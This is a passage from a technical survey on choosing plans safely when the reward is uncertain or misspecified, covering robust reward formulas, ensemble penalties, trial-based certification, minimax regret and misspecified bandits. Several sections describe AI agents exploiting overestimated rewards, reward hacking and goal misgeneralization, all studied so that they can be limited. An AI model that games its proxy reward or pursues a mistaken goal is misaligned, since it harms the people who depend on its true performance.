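To guard against errors in the reward itself, one can apply the same method to the reward of each answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start with a reward model that gives a probability distribution p for an answer's reward r instead of a single score. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) An adversary can replace p with any distribution Q but pays β times the KL divergence of Q from p. The answer's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

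r̃ = min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + β × KL ).

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, with −r as the error and t = 1/β, gives

E_Q[−r] ≤ β × (KL + log E_p[exp(−r/β)]).

Rearranging shows that the total can't be below −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]. The adversary reaches this value by choosing Q proportional to p × exp(−r/β), so

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the expectation is exp(−m/β + s²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

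r̃ = m − s²/(2β).

Suppose β = 0.5. An answer with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0 has an effective reward of 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. An answer with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.3 has an effective reward of 1.5 − 0.09 = 1.41, so the agent prefers it despite its lower mean. The adversary's best move against the first answer is to lower its average reward from 2.0 to 0. This shift has a KL divergence of 2, which adds a penalty of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the total is 0 + 1 = 1.0. The agent prefers the first answer when β is above 0.91.

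For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the strength of the agent's KL penalty for departing from μ, though they note that the two needn't be equal. Nothing in the data determines β, so the effective reward isn't a confidence limit. But if the true reward distribution has a KL divergence of at most κ from p, the average true reward is guaranteed to be at least r̃ − βκ.

Developers often get p by training several reward models and treating their scores as equally likely. Hahami and colleagues show that three common ways of combining these scores fit the formula. Averaging them corresponds to a very large β, and taking the lowest corresponds to β approaching zero. Subtracting 1/(2β) times the variance from the average gives the formula's exact value if the scores are normally distributed.

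Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 3 and the other two give it −1. The average is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact effective reward | Average − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a value far below the lowest score, −1, even though no reweighted average of the ten models could be lower than that score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because the exact formula is sensitive to single low scores. But the variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble, and with five models its typical relative error is about 71%.

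Hahami and colleagues cite two 2024 studies on how well ensembles work. Coste and colleagues found that combining scores cautiously reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions for both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but noted that the models in an ensemble can share errors. They also found that taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging if the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

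Shared errors are a serious limitation because the variance between models measures only their disagreement. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 0.8 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.6. The total standard deviation is 1.0, so at β = 0.5 the penalty should be 1.0. But the variance between models is only about 0.36, because it omits the 0.64 that comes from the shared part. If all ten models overestimate an answer by 102, there is no penalty. An agent that searches for high effective rewards will therefore favor answers that all the models overestimate by similar amounts.

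Models trained on the same preference data are likely to share errors, and in some ensembles designed to save compute, the models even share most of their network. Adding more models improves the estimate of how much they disagree but does not reveal the errors they share.

### How many trials a guarantee takes

People can check for errors directly by drawing plans from μ, finding out their true value and counting failures. Suppose n independent trials produce no failure. If the failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate,

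p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The reversed KL ball gives the same result. If a distribution moves probability p to an outcome that never occurred and scales down the other probabilities proportionally, the divergence of the data from that distribution is −log(1 − p). A ball of radius 3/n therefore allows an unseen failure to have a probability of up to about 3/n.

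If 100 trials turn up no error, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of the 1,000 plans are bad. If we also know that no overestimate exceeds 102, then k is at most about 3. This bound is about thirty times the true value of 0.102, but it is valid, unlike the bound of zero from the f-divergence ball.

Now suppose a failure costs at most 1,000 and the agent is a 0.1-quantilizer. It fails at most ten times as often as μ, so its expected loss from failures is at most 10 × p × 1,000 = 10,000p. To certify that this is no more than 1, people need p ≤ 0.0001, which takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. In general, the number of trials is about

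3 × (largest damage) / (q × acceptable expected loss).

The certificate would take 300,000 trials with q = 0.01, and 30 million with q = 0.1 and a largest damage of a million. If one failure occurs, the upper limit on the failure probability rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the original certificate takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000.

A safe system can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 0.00001, a tenth of the permitted rate, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

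The cap on damage has to come from knowledge outside the trials, because trials without failures don't show how bad a failure would be. The trials must also be independent, and people must be able to recognise failures, which may be easy with thirty thousand answers to factual questions but would not be with as many business strategies.

The test needs far fewer trials when we cap density ratios than when we limit chi-squared divergence. A 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9, but another agent with the same divergence could concentrate on the failures. At a failure rate of 0.0001, its expected loss could be about 30 instead of 1. Certifying an expected loss of 1 for every agent with this divergence would take about 27 million trials.

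Testing the agent's own choices takes even fewer trials. Only about 3,000 of the 30,000 draws from μ fall in the top tenth, where the quantilizer picks its plans. Drawing 3,000 plans from the quantilizer and finding no failure gives the same certificate, since 3/3,000 × 1,000 = 1. But that certificate is valid only for the proxy that ranked the plans, and getting it requires trying out plans that the agent prefers. The certificate from the 30,000 draws from μ holds for every proxy and any q of at least 0.1.

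### When the choice of plan changes the uncertainty

Many of the methods above use one radius for all plans. That suits a newsvendor whose order doesn't affect demand, but for an agent, how much is known about an outcome depends on the plan it chooses. Searching for high scores tends to select plans with little data, as in the earlier example with 1,000 actions. One margin computed from all the data would be far too small for those plans, so each kind of plan needs its own margin, as under the pessimism principle.

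Acting can also change the circumstances. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (Luo and Mehrotra, 2018) replaces the fixed set S with a set S(x) that depends on the plan. In one example, a newsvendor also sets the price, which affects demand. In another, investing in a road network makes its links less likely to fail in a disaster. The paper shows how to rewrite such problems for moment sets, f-divergence balls and Wasserstein balls, among others. The resulting problems are often non-convex and need global optimization methods, which can be slow.

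If plan x may shift the distribution of circumstances by up to δ(x), the radius of a Wasserstein ball has to be the sampling radius plus δ(x), and the bound on the loss rises by up to L × δ(x). More data from μ reduces the sampling radius but not δ(x). For example, a recommender system trained on people's past clicks may change what they want, and designers can't tell from those clicks by how much. Luo and Mehrotra's method needs this dependence on the plan as an input. For a plan that nobody has tried, designers have to get it from small trials or from an understanding of how the plan works.

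## Minimizing worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Max-min choice ranks plans by their lowest value over the ambiguity set, so an objective under which every plan does badly can determine the choice by itself. Suppose plan A is worth 10 under one possible objective and 1 under another, while plan B is worth 6 and 2. Max-min selects B because its lowest value is 2 and A's is 1. But B is worth 4 less than A if the first objective is the true one, and only 1 more if the second is.

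Minimax regret compares each plan with the best plan under the same objective. A's regret is 0 under the first objective and 1 under the second, while B's is 4 and 0. Picking A therefore limits regret to 1, and picking A 80% of the time limits expected regret to 0.8. Both plans score poorly under the second objective, but A's regret there includes only its shortfall of 1 relative to B.

Adding the same number to every plan's value under one objective leaves all regrets unchanged, although it can change the max-min choice. This matters for learned objectives because people who compare two answers reveal only a difference in value. A reward model that added 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would predict the same comparisons. Scale still matters, since doubling all the values under an objective doubles its regrets.

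Minimax regret goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that in 1951 Savage called Abraham Wald's older worst-case criterion "ultrapessimistic". Decision theorists then used minimax regret mostly for uncertainty about the state of the world. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes its use for imprecisely known utility functions as recent.

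### Asking questions to shrink the set

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied minimax regret to agents that know how their environment works but have only upper and lower bounds on the rewards. With d for the agent's occupancy measure and g for that of a rival policy, they look for the d that achieves

min over d of ( max over r in S and over g of Σ (g − d) × r ).

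If the result is 5 and the true reward is in the set, no policy can beat the agent's by more than 5.

Their algorithm keeps a list of possible rewards, each paired with a rival policy. It finds the policy whose maximum regret over the list is smallest, then searches the full set of possible rewards for the reward and rival that give this policy the most regret. If the new pair causes more regret than any pair on the list, the algorithm adds it and repeats the process. Otherwise the policy is optimal.

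People can then narrow the set by answering questions such as "Is the reward for this action in this state at least 4?" The threshold is the midpoint of the reward's current range, so either answer halves the range. To decide which reward to ask about, the algorithm multiplies the width of each range by how often the agent's policy or the rival's would collect that reward, and picks the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects doesn't affect the regret between them.

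In random environments with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The reward ranges still had 68% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty was irrelevant to choosing a policy. In a simulated computing centre with 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered 12% of the combinations. The same way of choosing questions covered 68% of the combinations when applied to max-min policies.

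After the first few questions, the regret-based method also had a higher worst-case value than the max-min methods, even though those methods are designed to maximize it. This happened because the regret-based method's questions removed more of the uncertainty that mattered.

The simulated users always answered correctly, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to later work. A single wrong answer can remove the true reward from the set, and then the bound no longer holds.

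### Irrelevant options and hard computations

A plan that the agent doesn't choose can change which of the others it does choose. Suppose it must pick one plan without randomizing:

| Plan | Value under objective 1 | Value under objective 2 | Worst regret without C | Worst regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 6 | – | 6 |

The agent picks A when C is unavailable but switches to B when C is added, because C raises the best achievable value under objective 2, and with it A's regret. Max-min picks B in both cases, and *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding or removing options never changes how max-min ranks the rest.

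The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* rejects it as a reason to dismiss minimax regret, but *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds the effect very widespread. This is worrying for an agent that searches a huge space of plans, since discovering one more strange plan could change its choice among the familiar ones.

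Adding a plan can change what minimax regret chooses only if the new plan is strictly the best under some objective in the set, a property that *Maximin Safety* (2015) uses as an axiom. So nobody can steer the agent by adding a plan that is worse than an existing one under every objective. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps this weaker axiom in a version of minimax regret for people who receive information in stages and want to stick to their original plan.

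Minimax regret is also harder to compute. For a fixed policy, finding the reward with the lowest return is a linear problem. Finding the reward with the highest regret requires choosing a reward and a rival policy together, and the rival's return is a product of these two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier's exact method needed a binary variable for every state-action pair, so it was feasible only for small environments. A linear approximation was much faster, with an average error well under 10%. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) proposed a more efficient method that uses the set of policies that are optimal for some possible reward.

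### Training language models against worst-case regret

For one kind of ambiguity set, the worst case has a simple formula even when there are astronomically many options. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start with a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward model. Expected return depends only on average rewards, so for each prompt the ball reduces to all objectives V whose errors add up to at most a budget δ:

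Σ |Vᵢ − Uᵢ| ≤ δ,

where i runs over all possible answers.

Let πᵢ be the probability that the agent gives answer i, and let Ū be its average score. Under any V, some single answer is best. If that is answer i, its lead over the agent is Uᵢ − Ū plus whatever the errors contribute. An adversary who raises Vᵢ by δ also raises the agent's average by δπᵢ, so the lead grows by δ(1 − πᵢ). Lowering another answer j instead would add only δπⱼ, which is never more. The worst regret is therefore

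max over i of [ Uᵢ − Ū + δ(1 − πᵢ) ].

Suppose there are two answers with scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and δ = 1. If the agent gives the top answer with probability p, its average score is 0.8 + 0.2p. The formula gives a regret of 1.2(1 − p) if the adversary raises the top answer and 0.8p if it raises the other. These are equal at p = 0.6, which is the minimax-regret choice:

| Policy | Worst regret | Worst value |
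|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 0.80 | 0 |
| 60/40 in favor of the top answer | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Even split | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Max-min picks the even split. At worst, the adversary reduces the value to Ū minus δ times the largest probability in π, whichever answer has that probability. With a budget of only 0.25, minimax regret gives the top answer 90% of the time, while max-min still splits evenly.

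With more answers, minimax regret sets a threshold t, which is 0.4 in the example. Each answer below the top one gets probability (Uᵢ − t)/δ if its score Uᵢ exceeds t and zero otherwise, and the top answer gets the rest. The max-min policy instead gives equal probability to some number of the best-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all the answers correctly, minimax regret achieves at least as much true value as max-min. But in that case always giving the top answer would be at least as good as either policy, so the theorem shows only that minimax regret loses no more true value than max-min when caution is unnecessary.

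As δ grows, the minimax-regret policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible answers. For a language model, nearly all of these are gibberish. The set has no base distribution to mark some answers as safer than others, so hedging widely can take the agent far from trusted behaviour.

The training algorithm avoids this extreme because it uses only answers that the model produces. It builds on GRPO, a standard method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the scores, and most of the bonus goes to high-scoring answers that the model rarely gives. The budget grows with the KL divergence from the original model, since the proxy is less reliable for unfamiliar answers.

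They trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and measured improvement with a separate reward model that the training never used directly. The table gives the peak improvement, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak held-out reward |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO without protection | 1.27 |
| PPO, another standard method, without protection | 1.20 |
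| Minimax regret, whole bonus to one answer | 1.17 |
| Ensemble average minus variance | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Max-min | 0.79 |

The version that gives the whole bonus to one answer follows the exact formula most closely, but it did worse than training without protection, so most of the advantage seems to come from the practical changes. The methods performed much more similarly when the proxy agreed with the held-out model on 95% of comparisons instead of 86%.

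The benchmark leaves out several things that matter for safety. Another reward model stood in for human judgement, and answers were limited to 128 tokens. The researchers tuned their settings with the held-out model, and finding the peak also requires access to it. No method used a KL penalty, the most common safeguard. An average over ordinary prompts is also a poor measure of rare, very bad answers.

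### Agents that learn the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal that happened to match the intended one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that looks for cheese in mazes. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, the mouse may learn to go to that corner.

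They compare two training objectives. The usual one, maximum expected value, trains the agent to maximize its average return over a fixed mix of mazes. Minimax expected regret trains the agent to minimize its expected regret when an adversary chooses the mix to make that regret as large as possible. Here the uncertainty is about which situations the agent will meet, and the true reward is known in all of them.

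Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, only 1% of training mazes have cheese away from the corner, and training can produce any policy whose average return is within 0.01 of the best. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes, or 0.01 on average, so training may produce it. If every maze after training has the cheese elsewhere, and ignoring it lowers the return by more than 0.5 each time, the mouse's average loss rises to more than 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the same result holds whenever the share of training mazes with cheese away from the corner is no larger than the training tolerance.

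Under minimax expected regret, a policy within 0.01 of the optimum has an expected regret of at most 0.01 on any mix of mazes, even one chosen by an adversary. This is because the mouse can see which maze it is in, so one policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero.

An adversary that minimized return instead could choose mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Every policy gets zero return in those mazes, so the mouse would learn nothing about the goal. The paper confirms that max-min training can produce goal misgeneralization when no policy can get much reward in some situations.

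In experiments on three simulated grid worlds, standard training needed about 10% of levels to be ones that distinguish the two goals in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third. Regret-based training usually needed fewer. In the world with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest method created new levels by editing existing ones and used the exact value of the highest achievable return. It remained robust at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

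When the highest achievable return is unknown, the methods estimate it from the best result so far. This failed in a world where a mouse collects keys to open chests. In the levels that distinguished the goals, the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so its estimated regret was too low and the adversary overlooked them. The editing method then did worse than standard training.

The theorem also requires the reward to be correct in the rare levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be. If the reward is wrong there, an adversary that trains the agent heavily on those levels will reinforce the mistake.

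### When every policy has high worst-case regret

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves a limit on what any choice rule can achieve. To remove the dependence on scale, Turner measures proportional regret:

(best possible return − actual return) / (best possible return − worst possible return).

This is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the worst one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change it.

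Suppose the set contains both a reward function and its negative. If returns under the first range from 0 to 10 and a policy earns 7, its proportional regret is 0.3. Under the negative, returns range from −10 to 0 and the same policy earns −7, so its proportional regret is 0.7. Negation turns the best policy into the worst, so the two figures add to 1 for any policy. At least one is therefore 0.5 or more, and no policy can guarantee losing less than half of the attainable value. Everitt and colleagues used the same kind of argument for corrupted rewards.

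The limit still applies if the negative is rescaled or shifted, so the set doesn't have to contain an obviously perverse objective. It applies whenever every state's reward could lie anywhere in some common interval, however narrow. Suppose a proxy gives states rewards between 0.2 and 0.8. If each reward could be wrong by up to 0.4, all of them could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, so the limit applies. If each could be wrong by at most 0.2, the state with the highest proxy reward is better than the one with the lowest under every objective in the set. No objective in the set can then be a reversal of another, so a better guarantee may be possible.

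Correcting the agent later can also limit regret. Suppose people can replace the agent's policy with the right one after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting state within k more. Turner proves that proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), which is about 0.1 when γ = 0.99 and t + k = 10. But if the agent must make an irreversible choice at the start, and the best option depends on which objective is right, the correction comes too late.

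### Low regret and harm

A limit on regret also limits how much worse than the baseline the outcome can be. But the lowest achievable limit may still be high, and minimizing worst-case regret counts a missed gain as being just as bad as a loss of the same size.

The 1,000-plan case shows how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that any one plan could be worth −100 and the rest are worth what the proxy predicts. The last plan has a score of 2, so if it is as good as it looks, neglecting it costs more than 1. Minimax regret therefore picks it more often than max-min does:

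| | Max-min | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the last plan | 0.22% | 1.2% |
| Worst expected regret over the set | 1.446 | 1.432 |
| Average true value | 0.55 | −0.43 |

Minimax regret lowers the worst regret by only 0.014. But the last plan's true value is −100, and the agent picks that plan more than five times as often as under max-min, so the agent does worse than a random draw from μ, which averages 0.40. Both rules used the same set of objectives, which included the true one.

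An outcome can also be terrible despite low regret if all the alternatives are terrible. An agent that evaluates regret afresh at each step could enter a situation with only bad options and have no regret from then on.

Comparing plans with the baseline instead of the best plan fixes the main problem. Petrik and colleagues do this for uncertainty about the environment. For uncertain objectives, the agent would calculate each plan's gain over the baseline under every possible objective, then choose the plan whose smallest gain is largest. This keeps the advantage of regret, since lowering every plan's value equally under one objective doesn't affect the choice. The agent also isn't penalized for missed opportunities, and copying the baseline guarantees a gain of zero. It therefore departs from the baseline only if it expects to do at least as well under every objective in the set.

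## Regret bounds for agents that keep learning from a misspecified model

Most of the guarantees so far concern an agent whose proxy is fixed before it acts. An agent that acts repeatedly can learn from the results, so its mistakes should become rarer. Research on bandits examines how far this holds when the agent's model can't fit the truth exactly.

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses from a set of options in each of T rounds. After each choice it observes a reward, which is the option's true value plus random noise. In a linear bandit, every option has d known features, and the agent estimates an option's value as a weighted sum of its features, using weights it has to learn. The model is misspecified by up to ε if no weights give every option's value exactly, but the best weights are off by at most ε on any option. Regret is now the sum, over all rounds, of the difference between the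 best option's value and the chosen option's value.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, analyse an algorithm that repeatedly measures a well-chosen sample of options and drops those that look clearly worse. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret is at most

d√T + ε√d × T.

The first term is d/√T per round, which goes to zero as T grows, but the second is ε√d per round however long the agent continues. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first term falls from 0.1 after a million rounds to 0.01 after a hundred million, while the second stays at 0.1, ten times the model error. An agent that knew the best weights from the start would lose at most 2ε = 0.02 per round.

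The difference comes from having to learn the weights. Suppose the agent measures 100 options, each with a different single feature at strength 1, and the true value of each is 0.01 higher than the best weights predict. The agent then learns weights that are all 0.01 too high, so it overestimates an option that has every feature at strength 0.1 by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. Repeating the measurements doesn't help, because the errors aren't random.

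A good choice of measurements limits this effect. If a share ρ(a) of the measurements goes to option a, the prediction for any other option is a sum of the measured rewards with coefficients ρ(a)c(a). The model errors therefore shift that prediction by at most ε × Σ ρ(a)|c(a)|, which is at most ε√(Σ ρ(a)c(a)²). Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that some choice of ρ keeps the sum under the root at or below d for every option at once. Lattimore and colleagues use a version with a weaker bound of 2d that needs few measurements. For d = 100, an agent that measures without noise can find an option within about 0.30 of the best by trying at most 627 options, even if there are billions.

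In ordinary prediction, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the n training cases, the average squared error is about d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the second term. The factor appears when an agent is looking for the best option, because it then needs accurate predictions for every option, including unusual ones.

For reinforcement learning with a simulator, the corresponding loss is at most about ε√d/(1 − γ)², where ε is the error in predicted discounted returns. With γ = 0.99 and the same d and ε, the bound is 1,000. If each reward is at most 1, returns can't exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative.

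### One good option among many

No algorithm can do much better in general. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. With d = 10,000, a million options can have feature vectors of length 1 that overlap by at most 0.105, where the overlap of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching features.

Suppose one of these options is worth 0.095 and the rest are worth nothing. If the weights are 0.095 times the good option's features, the model's prediction is exact for that option and at most 0.105 × 0.095 < 0.01 for any other, so every prediction is within ε = 0.01 of the true value. The same is true whichever option is the good one, so the agent can't use the features to find it. Even without noise, the agent has to try about half a million options on average, and it loses 0.095 each time it tries a wrong one.

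In general, with k options, this construction forces a regret of at least

ε × min(T, (k − 1)/2) × √((d − 1)/(8 log k)).

This matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the number of options is comparable to the number of rounds. Demanding more accuracy makes the search infeasible. With d = 10,000 and enough options, finding one within 2ε of the best can take more than 10¹³⁵ tries.

The construction is much weaker for small problems. With d = 100 and 1,000 options, it gives a loss of only 0.013 per round, and after enough rounds the agent will have tried every option. It applies best to an agent that has far too many possible plans to try them all.

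*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) considers a linear model that is exactly right about every option except one, where the error can be large. The paper proves that any algorithm with regret of about d√T on all truly linear problems must have regret proportional to T on some problem where the model has such an error.

The proof starts with a linear problem that has about √T options. An algorithm that does well on it makes only about √T poor choices, so it tries at least one poor option only a few times. In a million rounds with 1,000 options and 5,000 poor choices, for example, some poor option gets at most five tries. The proof then raises that option's true value above all the others. A few noisy tries may not reveal the change, so with a fixed probability the algorithm carries on as before and misses the best option in nearly every round. The algorithm is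 efficient when the model is right because it doesn't recheck options that the model has ruled out.

In both constructions, the agent has high regret because it never finds an unusually good option, but its loss against a baseline of ordinary options can be zero. When the proxy was fixed, overestimates caused most of the harm. A learner that sees true rewards discovers an overestimate by acting on it, but an underestimate can last because the agent has no reason to try the underestimated option.

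A learner that fits all its data to a wrong model can still end up worse off than if it had kept to a familiar option. Ghosh and colleagues prove that OFUL, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest plausible value, can fail with just two options and one feature. For instance, suppose the feature is 1 for option A and 2 for option B, and their true values are −0.2 and −0.1. Fitting the model to A's value gives a weight of −0.2, which predicts −0.4 for B. Fitting it to B's value gives a weight of −0.05, which predicts −0.05 for A. Either way A looks better, so the agent settles on A and gets 0.1 less per round than it would from B, however often it tried B at first.

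Keeping a separate average reward for each of N options avoids this, and the regret is about √(NT). Ghosh and colleagues propose trying d + 1 options to test whether the rewards are linear in the features, and ignoring the features if the test shows they aren't. This works if many options depart from linearity, but the test can easily miss a single one that does. With d = 100 and 1,000 options, a random sample of 101 includes that option only about 10% of the time.

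### Errors that a learner can tolerate

Some errors do no lasting damage. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, extend their 2023 work on errors that shrink near the best option. Let V* be the value of the best option and U the model with its best weights. For some ρ below 1, every option x must satisfy

|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ρ × (V* − V(x)).

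With ρ = 0.1, the model's error can be up to 0.05 for an option worth 0.5 less than the best, but must be zero for the best option, so the best option also has the highest score. An option that scores within η of the top has regret r of at most η + ρr, which means r is at most η/(1 − ρ). Misspecification therefore multiplies the bound on regret from the agent's other errors by 1/(1 − ρ), but adds no separate term.

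Liu and colleagues prove that regret then grows only like √T. The standard algorithm LinUCB achieves this rate when ρ is at most about 1/(d√(log T)), and a version of the elimination algorithm does when ρ is at most about 1/√d.

The condition allows enormous errors as long as they don't make a bad option look best. If the last of the 1,000 plans scored 0.9 instead of 2, the error would be 100.9, but ρ = 0.999 would allow it. With its actual score of 2, ρ would have to be 1.01, which is too high. With ρ = 0.1, the plan could score no more than about −90. So the condition only covers models that already identify disastrous plans.

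*On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) assumes instead that the best option beats every worse one by at least Δ. If the model error is below about Δ/√d, the total regret is, with high probability, at most about d²/Δ for any number of rounds. With d = 100 and Δ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.05 and the regret bound is about 20,000. The paper's algorithm updates its weights only after choices whose features it had little data on. The number of such choices is limited, so model errors can't keep building up in the estimates. An older algorithm, SupLinUCB, achieves a similar result without knowing Δ. When the model error is above the threshold, the hidden-option construction shows that efficient learning is impossible in general.

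These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are large here. With the theorem's constants included, the error in this example would have to be below about 0.00014, even without noise. The gap between the two best options also tends to be tiny when there are many options. In the 1,000-plan case, it is only 0.001.

Another way to relax the assumption is to average the error. In *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021) study problems where the circumstances and available options can change every round. They take the model's largest squared error on any available option in each round, average it over the rounds, and use the square root in place of ε. If the model is off by 1 in one round out of 10,000 and otherwise exact, this reduces ε from 1 to 0.01. With d = 100, the permitted loss per round falls from 10, more than the agent could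 lose, to 0.1.

This averages over circumstances, not over options. If the model badly misjudges one option, that error counts in full whenever the option is available, even if people would almost never choose it. The last of the 1,000 plans is available in every round, so averaging doesn't reduce the error on it.

### When nobody knows how wrong the model is

When the options never change, the elimination algorithm doesn't need ε as an input. Running it without ε multiplies the second term of the bound by only log T.

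The problem is harder when the available options change between rounds, and Lattimore and colleagues give an example in which LinUCB fails. Two features have true weights of 0.5 and −0.5. In each round of the first half, the agent has only one option, with one feature at strength ε and the other at zero. With ε = 0.01, the true weights would make these options worth 0.005 and −0.005, but model errors of 0.01 make them worth −0.005 and 0.005. The agent therefore learns the weights with their signs reversed.

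In the second half, the agent chooses between an option worth 0 and one with features 2 and 1, which is worth 0.5. It predicts that the second is worth −0.5, so it never picks it. The loss is 0.5 per round no matter how small ε is, provided the first half lasts long enough for the agent to become confident. A tiny error can mislead the agent this much because the stakes in the choices it learned from were also tiny.

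A corrected version of the algorithm adds an uncertainty bonus that depends on ε, so using it requires knowing ε. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could work without being given ε, and Foster and colleagues found one that can. It combines several copies of a learning algorithm, each tuned to a different value of ε, and its regret is the best possible for the actual value, up to logarithmic factors.

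The agent adapts to the misspecification error ε, but nobody can say in advance how large the loss may be. Foster and colleagues note that ε seems impossible to estimate without knowing the true values.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) object that bounds with an ε × T term typically require a model that is nearly right everywhere, while realistic models are often accurate only within particular regions. They let a hypothesis leave part of the world open by giving a set of probability distributions over outcomes for each option. Each round, an adversary who has seen everything so far can pick any distribution in the set as the actual one. This approach belongs to infra-Bayesianism, which generalizes Bayesian reasoning to worlds too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe in full.

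The agent makes the max-min choice over these sets, but now has to learn which sets are correct. Its regret is how far its rewards fall short of what it could guarantee with the best option if it knew the true sets from the start.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every day. The expected number of leisure trips is steady, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on factors such as the weather and the films showing. Suppose setting X makes drivers wait 10 seconds on the way to the beach and 50 on the way to the cinema, while setting Y makes everyone wait 30. If the hypothesis doesn't specify the split, the worst-case average wait is 50 seconds for X and 30 for Y. An agent with low regret only has to get its average wait down to about 30 seconds, even if everyone goes to the beach and X would have made them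 wait only 10.

Against this weaker benchmark, Kosoy proves that regret grows only like √T, up to logarithms, with no ε term. The guarantee holds as long as one of the agent's hypotheses makes only true claims, even if it describes the environment incompletely. More specific hypotheses can raise the standard. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that 90% of trips go to the beach, and this is true, X has an average wait of 14 seconds and the agent's average wait has to approach that. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret against every hypothesis does about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

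The theorem requires hypotheses that form a linear family with few dimensions and constrain average outcomes by equations, such as a fixed expected number of trips. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses that are inequalities on expected reward often have poor regret bounds. This is a serious restriction for bounding harm, because a claim that an option is worth at least a certain amount is an inequality.

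Appel and Kosoy's later theory is more general and also covers episodic reinforcement learning. They characterize when regret can grow no faster than a power of T with exponent below 1, but their algorithms aren't computationally efficient.

### Seeing the true reward

All these theorems assume that the agent learns the true reward of each choice, apart from noise that averages out. In Appel and Kosoy's version, the agent calculates the reward from its observations using a known formula. An agent that learns from ratings or from a reward model observes U instead of V.

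Suppose an agent can choose repeatedly among the 1,000 plans, with no noise. If it sees true values, trying every plan once incurs a total regret of 599.5, including 100.999 for the last plan. After that it can always pick the best plan, so its average regret over a million rounds is about 0.0006. If it sees only proxy scores, it settles on the last plan, and further learning makes it more confident in that wrong choice. It then loses 100.999 in every later round, while its regret as measured by the proxy stays at zero.

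### Low regret and a single catastrophe

Bandit theorems also assume that the agent's actions cannot take away its future options. Rewards usually lie in a known, narrow range, such as −1 to 1 in the work of Foster and colleagues, so no single round can do much damage.

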